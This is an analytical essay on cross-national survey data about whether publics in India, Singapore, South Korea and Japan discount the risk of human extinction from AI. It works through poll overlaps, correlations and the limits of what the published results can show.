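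Japan doesn't fit this pattern well, since fewer than half of Japanese respondents were excited about AI products and only 28% were willing to trust AI systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes the Japanese as pessimistic about AI, in sharp contrast to people elsewhere in Asia. This description and the MIT essay's could both be correct, because someone can expect little from AI without fearing it.

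### Large benefits and a 5% chance of extinction

Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases but sees a 5% chance that it kills everyone could honestly say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, because today's products are useful and the danger would come from more powerful systems.

The answer is less obvious when a question invites people to weigh everything AI might do, as Deltapoll's question about potential risks and benefits did. Suppose *p* is the chance of extinction, *L* is how bad extinction would be and *B* is how good AI's success would be. A person who weights each outcome by its probability will see more benefit than harm only if

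(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

If *p* is 0.05, *L* must be less than 19 times *B* (0.95 divided by 0.05). If someone considers extinction a hundred times as bad as success would be good, *p* must be below about 1%. A favourable answer from a respondent who reasons this way is therefore some evidence that they think extinction very unlikely or don't consider it overwhelmingly bad. But few people do this arithmetic while filling in a questionnaire, and the pollster doesn't learn their *p* or *L*.

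Answers about overall benefit also vary widely between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Elsey and Moss put the figure at 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and gave respondents fewer levels of good and harm to choose from, which probably explains much of the gap. American views on extinction are unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so a country's measured optimism is a poor guide to its people's views on extinction risk.

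### What nine countries can and can't show

In Deltapoll's 2023 survey for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, South Korea had the strongest support for the extinction statement and a favourable view of AI's benefits and risks, while Germany had the weakest support and an unfavourable view. Both countries contradict the rule that optimistic publics care less about extinction.

Two countries are enough to disprove a rule that allows no exceptions, but too few to show that the opposite is generally true. If the nine countries were a random sample, the correlation between optimism and support for the statement would need to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. With four countries, it would need to be stronger than 0.95.

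Such correlations can depend heavily on a single country. In the Google study, the correlation between the share of people who were mainly excited about AI and the share who thought it very or extremely likely to destroy humanity is 0.65 across India, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. It falls to 0.21 without India, where people may agree with survey statements out of habit.

Even a reliable correlation between countries wouldn't show that the same relationship holds among the people within them. The invented figures below are for two countries with the same levels of support for the extinction statement as South Korea and Germany.

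| Invented example, % | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists as a share of the public | 70 | 35 |
| Support for the statement among optimists | 50 | 30 |
| Support among everyone else | 70 | 45 |
| Support in the whole country | 56 | 40 |

Optimists in both countries are less likely than other people in their country to support the statement, but the country with more optimists has more support for it. This could happen if, say, newspapers in Country A covered every aspect of AI more heavily. To learn whether optimistic individuals discount extinction, researchers have to compare each person's answers to both questions.

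### How many people must hold both views

If *a* per cent of a sample give one answer and *b* per cent give another, the share who gave both is at least

max(0, *a* + *b* − 100)

and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. In South Korea, 56% agreed with the extinction statement. For the minimum overlap to be above zero, more than 44% must have said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's summary says only that this was the most common answer, and the most common answer could have been below 44% if many people chose other options. The published summary therefore guarantees no overlap at all, although a substantial one is likely.

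Another South Korean survey suggests how large the overlap could be. According to Siasat Daily's *60 pc S Koreans say AI could bring more good than harm*, 19% of respondents saw more dangers than benefits and 24% saw an even balance, which leaves 57% who saw more benefits. If Deltapoll's respondents had answered the same way, at least 13% of them would have held both views. The share would have been 32% if the two answers were unrelated.

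The Google study is more useful because Ipsos asked the same people about both their feelings and the destruction of humanity. The table shows the formula applied to those answers, in percentages.

| Google study, 2025 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 69 | 56 | 65 | 44 |
| Destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely | 71 | 57 | 58 | 54 |
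| Both answers, minimum | 40 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Both answers, if unrelated | 49 | 32 | 38 | 24 |
| Minimum as a share of excited people | 58 | 23 | 35 | 0 |

At least a third of excited South Koreans and nearly a quarter of excited Singaporeans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The minimum overlap for Japan is zero because the two shares don't add up to more than 100%, but the actual overlap could be as high as 44%. Without the "somewhat likely" answers, the minimum falls to 15% in India and to zero in the other three countries. The evidence for an overlap outside India therefore depends on treating "somewhat likely" as a sincere answer, which is doubtful for some South Koreans and Japanese.

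*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* found similar mixed feelings in Singapore. Of those surveyed, 62% had at least some hope that AI would improve quality of life, 51% had at least some fear that it would unintentionally harm humans, and 87% feared more data collection and mass surveillance. At least 13% therefore had both the hope and the fear of harm, and at least 49% had both the hope and the fear of surveillance. "Harm to humans" could mean a faulty diagnosis, so this is evidence of ambivalence rather than of fear of extinction.

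### Do people who see benefits see less danger?

A minimum overlap can't show whether optimism makes fear less likely, but research on the affect heuristic gives reason to expect that it does. Psychologists have found that people who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, as if both ratings came from one general feeling.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants rated 71 statements about what AI might do, and perceived risk and perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.52. This appears to confirm the pattern for AI, but the correlation compares topics rather than people. Medical diagnosis by AI had the highest rating for benefit, and misuse by criminals had the highest for risk. If everyone agreed that diagnosis is useful and crime is dangerous, that would produce a negative correlation even if the people who saw the greatest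 benefits in AI also saw the greatest risks.

People's overall judgements of AI seem to depend on both perceived benefit and perceived risk. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. In the Chinese sample, perceived benefit raised the overall value people saw in AI about as much as perceived risk lowered it (coefficients of 0.48 and −0.46). A favourable view could therefore reflect either high perceived benefit or low perceived risk. Both groups were small convenience samples, so they can't represent either country.

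Japan has better evidence on individuals. In *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity*, Hitsuwari and Takano (2025) gave 554 Japanese people a five-item questionnaire that measures acceptance and fear of AI separately. The acceptance items include the statement that AI will benefit humankind, and the fear items include the statement that it will destroy humankind. After controlling for attitudes towards ambiguity, the researchers found a correlation of −0.38 between acceptance and fear, meaning that respondents who accepted AI more tended to fear it less.

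The link is far from strong enough to infer one attitude from the other. Suppose the scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, and split the sample into halves on each. With a correlation *r*, the share of the more accepting half who are also in the more fearful half is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

For a correlation of −0.38, this share is 38%, compared with 50% if the attitudes were unrelated. Without the adjustment for people's preference for clear-cut answers, the study's estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.2, which raises the share to roughly 43%. The correlation is weaker partly because people with that preference scored higher on both acceptance and fear. The fear items also cover job losses and fear in general, so the correlation between acceptance and belief in extinction alone could be stronger or weaker.

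*GAAIS-J* (2025), a study of 3,689 Japanese people recruited online, also found that positive and negative attitudes to AI form two separate dimensions. How often people used generative AI correlated at 0.31 with positive attitudes but only 0.09, ignoring the sign, with negative ones. The sign is hard to interpret because people with higher negative scores apparently distrusted AI less, which suggests the researchers scored that scale in reverse. Separate dimensions can also appear because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. But if positive and negative attitudes were simply opposites, frequency of use should have been about equally related to both.

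American data suggest that optimism about AI may reduce support for a pause in research while leaving support for regulation widespread. Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to separate the effects of several beliefs about AI. Americans who expected it to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, while those who thought extinction more likely tended to support one. But 48% of Americans expected more good than harm and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, so at least 18% held both views.

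Individual ratings from *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) could be used to test more directly whether people who expect great benefits from AI think it less likely to destroy humanity. The study asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts to rate possible developments over the next ten years, including that AI "destroys humanity". There are no known comparable data on extinction alone for Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India.

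### Does one worry displace another?

People in all four countries often express concern about jobs, fraud and false information. If worrying about one AI risk left people less attention for others, this would suggest that they give little thought to extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of that idea in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK.

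Participants who read headlines about AI wiping out humanity became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophic risks. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi argues that public debate needn't be "either-or". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule.

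*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, draws a narrower conclusion from the experiments. It accepts them as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals, but notes that such talk could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

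The experiments make it risky to infer that Asian publics concerned about fake videos are unconcerned about extinction. However, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, not whether news about present harms or AI's benefits reduces concern about extinction. None of their participants came from the four countries.

### Cheap agreement and low salience

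Defenders of the claim can reply that agreeing with the extinction statement commits respondents to nothing. Rethink Priorities warns that people who agree may not support policies that would put AI on a par with pandemics or nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to treating South Korea's 56% as a demand for action. But it doesn't explain why South Koreans were more willing than Germans to agree, since agreeing was equally noncommittal in both countries.

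Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, is another possible explanation for the 56%, but it would have to be extreme to account for all of it. At most 13% of South Koreans disagreed with the statement, so sincere supporters would still outnumber opponents unless at least 43% of the sample (56 minus 13) agreed only out of habit.

The most serious reply is that low salience is itself a form of discounting. A person who never thinks about extinction won't vote, donate or protest because of it, and so behaves like someone who has considered the risk and dismissed it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that existential risk did poorly in its message test in every demographic group, which fits this argument.

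If discounting extinction risk means giving it little attention, Western publics discount it too. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue, and that losing control of AI was less salient than misinformation, automation or surveillance. Elsey and Moss found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Low salience also doesn't show what people would say after thinking about the risk. A good argument might change the mind of someone who has never considered it, but someone who has weighed and rejected it has probably heard the arguments already.

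### The four readings in each country

The table gives a verdict on each meaning of the claim that people "discount extinction risk".

| Meaning | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They think it improbable | Probably false, but weak data | Probably false | Probably false | Probably false |
| They give it low priority | No data | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| They don't raise it unprompted | Probably true in 2019 | No data | Probably true in 2019 | No data |
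| They accept it for the benefits | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

In an Ipsos poll, 24% of respondents in India, 31% in Japan and 35% in both Singapore and South Korea said the destruction of humanity by 2050 was "not very" or "not at all" likely, compared with 42% in the United States and 61% in Germany. Respondents in all four Asian countries were less dismissive than Americans, though chance could explain the 7-point gaps for Singapore and South Korea. A preference for middle answers probably lowered the Japanese and South Korean figures, and the Indian sample left out most of the country.

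The evidence on priority comes from Deltapoll, which found support for the extinction statement in three of the four countries. The verdict is "doubtful" rather than "false" because no pollster asked respondents to rank extinction from AI against other problems, and a ranking might well produce a different result. Among Americans who rejected the statement, 36% told Rethink Priorities that other priorities were more important, and many who accepted it might have said the same if asked to choose.

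Answers to Kelley and colleagues' open question put a rough upper limit on how salient extinction risk was. Worry of every kind made up 9% of answers in India and 14% in South Korea, so mentions of extinction must have been rare. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT's release, and its respondents were internet users who had already heard of AI. No comparable figures are known for Japan or Singapore.

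The last meaning, that people accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, would matter most if true, because a government could cite it as consent. The closest evidence concerns milder trade-offs. In the survey reported by Siasat Daily, 55% of South Koreans said innovation mattered more than regulation. The dangers they named most often were malfunction (18.5%) and malicious use (18.3%). The published results don't show that anyone told them what chance of extinction they would be accepting.
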